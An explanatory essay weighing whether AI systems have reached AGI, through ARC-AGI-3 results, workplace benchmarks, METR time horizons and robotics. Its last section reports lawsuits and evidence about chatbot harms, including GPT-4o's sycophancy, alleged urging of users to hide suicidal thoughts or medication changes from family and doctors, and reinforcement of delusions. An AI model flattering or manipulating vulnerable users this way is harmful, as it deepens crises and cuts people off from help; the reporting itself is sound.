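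Their argument still allows some rankings. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 and an educated adult can't be ranked this way, because the model reads faster but the adult remembers what happened last week.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard, because apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. This is a good reason not to define intelligence in general by a list of human abilities, but it is a weaker objection to asking whether AI has reached the human level, because that question already takes people as the standard. A machine might do very well without a human kind of memory, but it would have to show this on tasks for which people rely on theirs.

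## Can they learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people?

Most tests measure what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns. On this view, someone who learns to play a new game well in an afternoon shows more intelligence than someone who needs ten years to play it equally well.

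### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as quoted by ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded. The definition takes into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The scope is the range of tasks, so a system that learns board games quickly but nothing else has little general intelligence. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has already met. Roughly, Chollet's measure divides this difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over all the tasks.

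Skill alone is a misleading measure of how efficiently a system learns, because developers can produce skill without efficient learning. A programmer could make a perfect player of noughts and crosses by storing the right reply to every position, and the program would have learned nothing. Enough training data has a similar effect in larger domains, since the system seldom meets anything very different from its examples.

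*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises doubts about whether intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but still treats efficient learning as a sign of it. This seems right. An old judge may learn slowly and still reason very well about the law. Chollet's measure is most useful for predicting how well a system will do work its developers did not prepare it for.

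### From puzzles to games

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People need about 30 seconds on average for each puzzle, and about five minutes for the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025.

ARC Prize believes that here too, developers improved models' skill by training them on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of ARC. The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, though this doesn't show how much they helped it.

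ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The instructions to an AI model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explains only how to reply.

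Players have to work out the rules by experimenting. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, they must find out how to move, what the guards do and where the patrols go. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Random key presses sometimes solve the first level, but later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that knowledge of human culture would help little.

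Developers can study 25 of the games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize withholds the other 110, which it made harder and different in kind. It tests the leading companies' models on 55 of these "semi-private" games and uses the remaining 55 for a public competition.

### How the scoring works

For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline, h, by the number of actions the system took, a, and squares the result:

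level score = (h/a)²

An unfinished level scores zero, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the maximum for a level as 1.15, or 115%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Thinking is free, however long it takes. Real games have at least six levels, but a game with five shows how the rule works:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
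|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Total (15)** | | | | **5.59** |

The system's score for the game is 5.59 ÷ 15, or about 37%. A further rule stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. A system that completes only four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

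Squaring sharply lowers the scores of inefficient models. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the baseline on a level, and a model that solved every level of every game right at that limit would score only 4%. A low score therefore doesn't show what share of the games a model solved.

### Is Astra's score 62.7% or 99.9%?

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. This is a large improvement in six months, even allowing for the severe scoring.

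OpenAI had already complained, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move. When the record grew too long, the harness also cut off the oldest moves.

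OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises the earlier part of a long session. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. These were OpenAI's own runs on the easier games, which ARC Prize doesn't accept as a measure of progress.

ARC Prize then tested Astra on the semi-private games both ways, using its standard harness and a "provider adapter" with OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each amount of reasoning that a user can select:

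| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Without extra reasoning, there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of the gain. Oddly, in the standard harness Astra scored twice as much with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes out its reasoning in its reply, which the harness does carry forward.

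The 99.9% is the best of six results, though the worst was only about three points lower. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, and that two Stanford researchers blamed such shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. The adapter scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have chosen the higher of two real results.

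The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every company's model is tested with the same software, the standard harness. It provides everything a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that. Many reports at the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is unfair because only Sol's score came from the standard harness.

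ARC Prize also distrusts harnesses because designers can build their own understanding of the games into them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. But this objection is weak against the adapter, which ARC Prize describes as only managing the model's record of its own work. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

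The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but 99.9% is probably fairer for comparing it with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had to rely on notes might do badly too. The lower score still shows a real weakness, since Astra often failed to write down what it would need.

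### How well do people do?

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people, out of about ten, completed every level of each game. It doesn't mean that every person could solve every game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that met this standard. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize paid more than 450 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, received no instructions, and earned an extra $5 for each game they solved.

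The 100% therefore means that at least one person solved each game. The published counts for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the counts make its estimate plausible.

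The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to produce the result it wanted. The complaint is partly justified. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones. The launch comparison, 100% for people and under 1% for AI, therefore exaggerated the gap.

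The same choice makes Astra's result more impressive. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

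Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It invented a shorthand, similar to algebra, for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and its planned sequence of moves. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate experiment, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others to deal with the guards and patrols.

People may have had an advantage because they saw a coloured picture, while the models received each grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark. ARC Prize disagrees, and cites the Duke result as evidence that a model can read the grids well enough when it has the right strategy. If perception holds models back, low scores underestimate their ability to learn.

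ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions, because they show how much experience of the game a player needed. People are still far more efficient when measured by cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

In April, when the best score was below 1%, ARC Prize wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and cited its human data as evidence. In September, it declined to call Astra AGI despite its score of 99.9%. These positions are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Failing to learn these games would therefore rule a system out, while learning them shows only that it can acquire some skills that efficiently.

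ARC Prize says the games are too limited to represent the real world. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Learning to manage a building site takes years, the goals change along the way, and a mistake may not become obvious for months. A system could learn every game quickly and still lack the lasting memory that such work requires.

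The score also leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it measures experience within a game but not what the system knew beforehand. The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, but they did not measure it. Astra was presumably trained on far more text than any person has read, including a great deal about games, and outsiders cannot easily rule out that it was also trained on games like these.

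*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Tufa Labs won the public competition with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The rules require entrants to run their systems offline, on a single graphics processor, within nine hours. The competition used different games from those in Astra's test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But if a small system designed for these games can score that highly, a high score by itself is weak evidence of general intelligence. It is stronger evidence when developers have not prepared the system for the test, and ARC Prize wants its official scores to come from such systems.

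Live Science reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. The index mostly measures existing skills, so the tie doesn't refute the gain in learning, but it suggests that the gain was narrower than the headline score implied.

Faisal also reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100% with the adapter, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer distinguish between the best systems under those conditions. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3 a game based agentic benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth version by March and planned a fifth. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. It thinks AGI should be declared when it can no longer find anything that people learn more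 efficiently than machines. That standard follows from its definition, but whether it is met also depends on how hard the testers look, and so far they have looked mostly at puzzles and games that take minutes.

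## Can they do most of the work that people are paid for?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is in some ways easier to check than a list of mental abilities, because employers and clients already judge whether work is good enough to pay for. But almost every word in it can be interpreted in more than one way.

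"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs someone to correct it as it works. "Outperform" means doing better than people, but OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which people, or whether slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price would count. "Systems" is plural, so perhaps one AI could drive taxis while another drafted contracts. "Economically valuable work" presumably includes nursing, building and cleaning. The charter doesn't define "most". OpenAI has since shifted its attention from AGI towards more immediate questions, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which describes the principles the company published that year.

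### Tasks, wages or jobs

Whether AI can do most paid work depends on what "most" means, as an invented economy of 100 workers shows. In this economy, 55 people do physical work for $40,000 a year, 25 are clerks paid $50,000, and 20 are specialists paid $150,000. The clerks and specialists work entirely at computers. An AI system outperforms people at 80% of the tasks in every office job but can't do any physical work. The table assumes that each worker's time and pay are spread evenly over the tasks in the job.

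| What "most" counts | Share the system can do, office work only | Share the system can do, all paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 80% | 36% |
| Wages | 80% | 53% |
| Whole jobs | 0% | 0% |

The system does most of the work by three of these six measures. Counting wages raises its share because the specialists earn so much, while counting whole jobs lowers it because every job still has some tasks that only a person can do.

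Measuring work by the wages paid for it seems closest to "economically valuable". But once AI does a kind of work cheaply, employers pay people less for it, so that work counts for less just as AI takes it over. Anyone using this measure would have to use wages from an earlier date. Counting whole jobs fits "highly autonomous" better, since a system that needs a person to do a fifth of every job is not working alone.

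### Claude Opus 4.5 and the vending machine

In the winter of 2025–26 the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that Opus 4.5 still could not do some useful mental work, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

One failure can't refute a claim about "most" work, but running a vending machine is a good example because none of the steps is hard. The owner orders stock, sets prices, notices what sells and remembers which supplier was late last month. Cotra thinks AI agents do badly at long, open-ended projects like this because they are weak at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and she doubts that a better prompt or harness would be enough to fix this. Many jobs need both abilities, so her objection applies to much more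 than vending machines. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd came to a similar conclusion about later models, which he considers superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost everyone at others.

Cotra doesn't find the argument about the word "AGI" very interesting and proposed a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to run robots that repair the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

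The milestone depends partly on what companies choose to do, since they could leave people in charge of power plants that AI was able to run. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work quickly once they can. Her milestone is also much harder to weaken than "most economically valuable work". But it doesn't measure whether AI can do most paid work. AI could replace every accountant and still depend on human miners, and a self-sufficient AI population would not need hairdressers or schoolteachers.

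### How long a task can they finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

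In December 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27-minute tasks with 80% success. On the curve that fits those two figures, the model would complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks. Few employers would keep someone who failed at more than half of such tasks, so the 80% figure is closer to what they care about, though even that allows one failure in five.

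| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The trend is still very steep. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months.

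The newest figures are the least reliable. METR's test set has few very long tasks, so when a model completes most of them, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would start to fall. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-day jobs, because time horizons are a good measure of progress in software but a poor guide to work in general. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models were no less successful at freelance projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

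### Tests of paid work

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 well-paid knowledge occupations in which Americans earn a combined $3 trillion a year. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the expert on 47.6% of 220 tasks, and GPT-5 on 38.8%, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*.

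Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones very likely do at least as well as the experts on most of the same tasks, but recent published scores aren't enough to confirm this. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 led a later version of the test with 1861 points on Elo, a rating system from chess. Elo points rank models against each other and don't by themselves show how often a model beats a professional. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, which is surprising because GDPval is the company's own test of something close to its definition.

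#### Freelance projects

AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI succeeds at a project if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

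At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable's score as 16.1%.) Opus 4.5, the model in Ball's claim, was among the earlier systems, which all scored 4.17% or less. *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) reports that the top score was still 15.8% on 7 September 2026. Astra had come out four days earlier, so it may not have been tested.

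The testers tried to help the models do as well as possible. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human judges passed 6.25%.

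In autumn 2025, the best AI matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on only one in forty freelance projects. The difference probably comes mostly from the kind of work. Models are good at producing documents and slides from clear instructions, and much weaker at operating design software and checking how the result looks. Freelance projects involve more of that second kind of work than office work as a whole does, so Fable 5 could probably do more than 15.8% of all office work.

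#### Office routines

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests more ordinary work. Its tasks come from patterns of use at Zapier, whose software connects other business programs. An agent might have to read a policy document, find the right customer record, update it, send a message and book a meeting, each in a different program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

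These scores depend heavily on how strictly the work is marked. OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5 17.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) gives the same model 48.6%, because it awards credit for each objective that a model completes without breaking a business rule. Fable completed 73% of objectives if rule violations are ignored. A system like that could be very useful to someone who checks every result, but not to someone who wants to hand over the work without checking it, since every model broke rules and even the most careful averaged about one violation for every two tasks. OpenAI published no human score next to Astra's 41.4%, so how far Astra is from a competent clerk can't be judged from that score.

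#### Work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has strong reason to automate as much AI research as it can. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This figure covers only successful tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone.

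Whether the best systems of late 2026 meet OpenAI's definition therefore depends on what its terms mean. They probably outperform people at most work if "work" means self-contained tasks in well-paid office jobs, and a person may choose the tasks and check the results. They don't meet the definition if "highly autonomous" means working without that help, as it appears to. No published test comes close to showing a system that does most jobs, or even most freelance projects, by itself.

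### From tasks to output

If AI can do so many tasks, companies should be producing a lot more. Software is the best place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and the models are very good at programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

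A gap of that size could arise if AI speeds up only the coding. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which matches the 180% rise in code, while design, testing and approval take as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, which allows 30% more releases. The real proportions may be different, and some of the extra code may be worse. The lack of extra downloads is less surprising, because people don't want more apps just because programmers can make them faster.

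McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

One explanation is slow adoption. Companies have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy their lawyers before they gain much from a new technology, so earnings could lag behind use by years. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, holds a version of this view. He thinks that by late 2024 models had enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business, and lacked only context, specialist knowledge and know-how, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

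The other explanation is that the systems still can't do the work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The research on tasks dates from 2023, when the best model's time horizon was a few minutes, so it shows little about the systems of 2026.

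The tests of paid work are better evidence, because they largely remove barriers to adoption such as cautious managers and legal departments. Fable 5 had the client's brief, the files, the software and plenty of time for the freelance projects, and it still fell short of the professional on about five in six. For whole projects, then, missing ability is a large part of the explanation. Wang's view doesn't really contradict this, because a new employee without context or know-how acquires them over a few months, and a system that can't do the same lacks an ability that the job requires.

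Slow adoption probably matters more for coding and other tasks that the models already do well, where the delay comes from everything around the task. Company earnings can't show which cause is larger, because even a very useful technology may leave profits unchanged if all competitors adopt it and pass the savings on to customers.

### Driving and housework

On 22 November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied sarcastically that we have superintelligence but still lack "level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training (NDTV, 2026).

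El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) defines Level 5 as driving without human help in all conditions, and LeCun is right that no car can do it. One reply was that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) confirms that robotaxis are in wide commercial use, though only in certain areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. The AGI Society points to safety research by Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo's 2025 comparison covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo ran the study itself, in cities it chose, but "superhuman" is a fair description of its cars' safety there.

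Level 5 is the wrong standard for a definition based on paid work, because a taxi driver in Phoenix doesn't have to be able to drive through a Norwegian snowstorm. A robotaxi that works only in Phoenix can still do her job. But the robotaxi is a specialised system, so it supports the case that AGI already exists only if the plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter allows a collection of narrow ones.

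Another reply was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, not just 20 hours. That is fair, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, far fewer than the billions of hours of driving data in LeCun's comparison. His argument is strong on how efficiently machines learn, but much weaker on what they can now do.

His claim about housework is better supported. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that no robot could clean a whole kitchen after a meal, and that none, apart from specialised cooking machines, had made a salad or a pasta dish. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, but took about twenty times as long as a person with a T-shirt that was inside out. Language models don't solve the problem either. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, and do much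 better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

Progress has been faster than some specialists expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges, such as hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key, and thought they would take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average. Most of the demonstrations also gave no evidence that the robot could handle a different lock or shirt, which a cleaner has to do in every new house.

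## What harm has come from people using these systems?

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, families have blamed chatbots for suicides, a killing and two deaths involving drugs or medication. Criminals have used AI to defraud people, spy on companies and make sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies have admitted some of these harms, but courts have not yet tested many of the most serious allegations.

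### The lawsuits over deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to bots on Character.AI, a service where language models play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court that October. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she said he had a romantic and sexual relationship with one bot, which falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also alleged that the service did not respond adequately when he began expressing thoughts of self-harm.

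On 7 January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement included Google, which had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The defendants also settled four other families' cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). According to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, the filing described a settlement "in principle" that still needed court approval. The terms were not public. The settlement does not establish whether the bot caused Setzer's death, since a company may pay to avoid a trial. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. In October 2026 it declared bankruptcy, Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares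 Bankruptcy* (2026), which could delay or reduce any money it still owes the families.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him instructions and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, as Hendrix reports in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). If those numbers are right, OpenAI could detect the danger but had no adequate response.

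OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused the death and blaming Raine's "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also said Raine had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he asked for help had ignored him. That history makes it unlikely that ChatGPT started his illness, but a chatbot can still make an existing crisis worse. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check whether either side has quoted them fairly. As far as public reports show, no court has ruled on the cause of his death.

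Several later lawsuits raise the same question with different evidence. One concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 at age 19. His parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs, then began doing so after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*. If the logs confirm this, they would show how the same person fared with two versions of the product, which is better evidence than most of these cases offer. OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available.

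Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule, which no doctor had approved, for stopping her medication, and advised her not to tell her doctor. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The steps from advice to death are easier to trace here than in a suicide, but her parents may still have to show that she would have stayed on the medication without GPT-4o's advice. They also point out that OpenAI's published rules did not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice was weaker.

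In October 2026 lawyers sued over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who they say had no history of mental illness. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that police found no family or emotional cause. So an earlier illness is a less likely explanation than in Raine's case. But teenagers can hide distress, and failing to find another cause doesn't establish that ChatGPT was responsible.

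Other suits concern delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and eventually that his mother was trying to kill him. Adams's estate has sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge allowed the Soelberg case to continue alongside the Adams case. The ruling addressed OpenAI's argument that the two cases were duplicates and did not decide what caused the deaths. Two more people, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued in October, alleging that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic.

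### Flattery

The Raine, Nelson, Wan and Soelberg cases all involve GPT-4o. It was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so it would appear in many lawsuits even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A separate reason to suspect GPT-4o is that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The company acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This happened partly because OpenAI had changed the training to give more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree even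 when they are wrong. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it released the update.

OpenAI admitted the behaviour but did not admit that anyone had come to harm. The update also can't explain Raine's death, which happened about two weeks before its release. His parents' complaint is about GPT-4o before the update, and OpenAI kept other versions of the model in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died. An editorial in Transformer, *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, suggests that GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy may have played a significant part in several suicides. This is plausible, and it is more plausible still that sycophancy contributed to delusions. If someone says their mother is a spy, a friend will usually object, while a flattering model may supply further reasons to believe it. Flattery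 is a weaker explanation when the complaint is that the model gave dangerous information, because a model that didn't flatter could do that too.

### How often does this happen?

Lawsuits can't show how common these problems are, because lawyers select the cases. The broadest estimate comes from OpenAI, which searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of crisis in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

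Both numbers are uncertain, because such conversations are rare and any method of finding them makes mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, the false alarms would come to about 0.1% of users, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't search the conversations.

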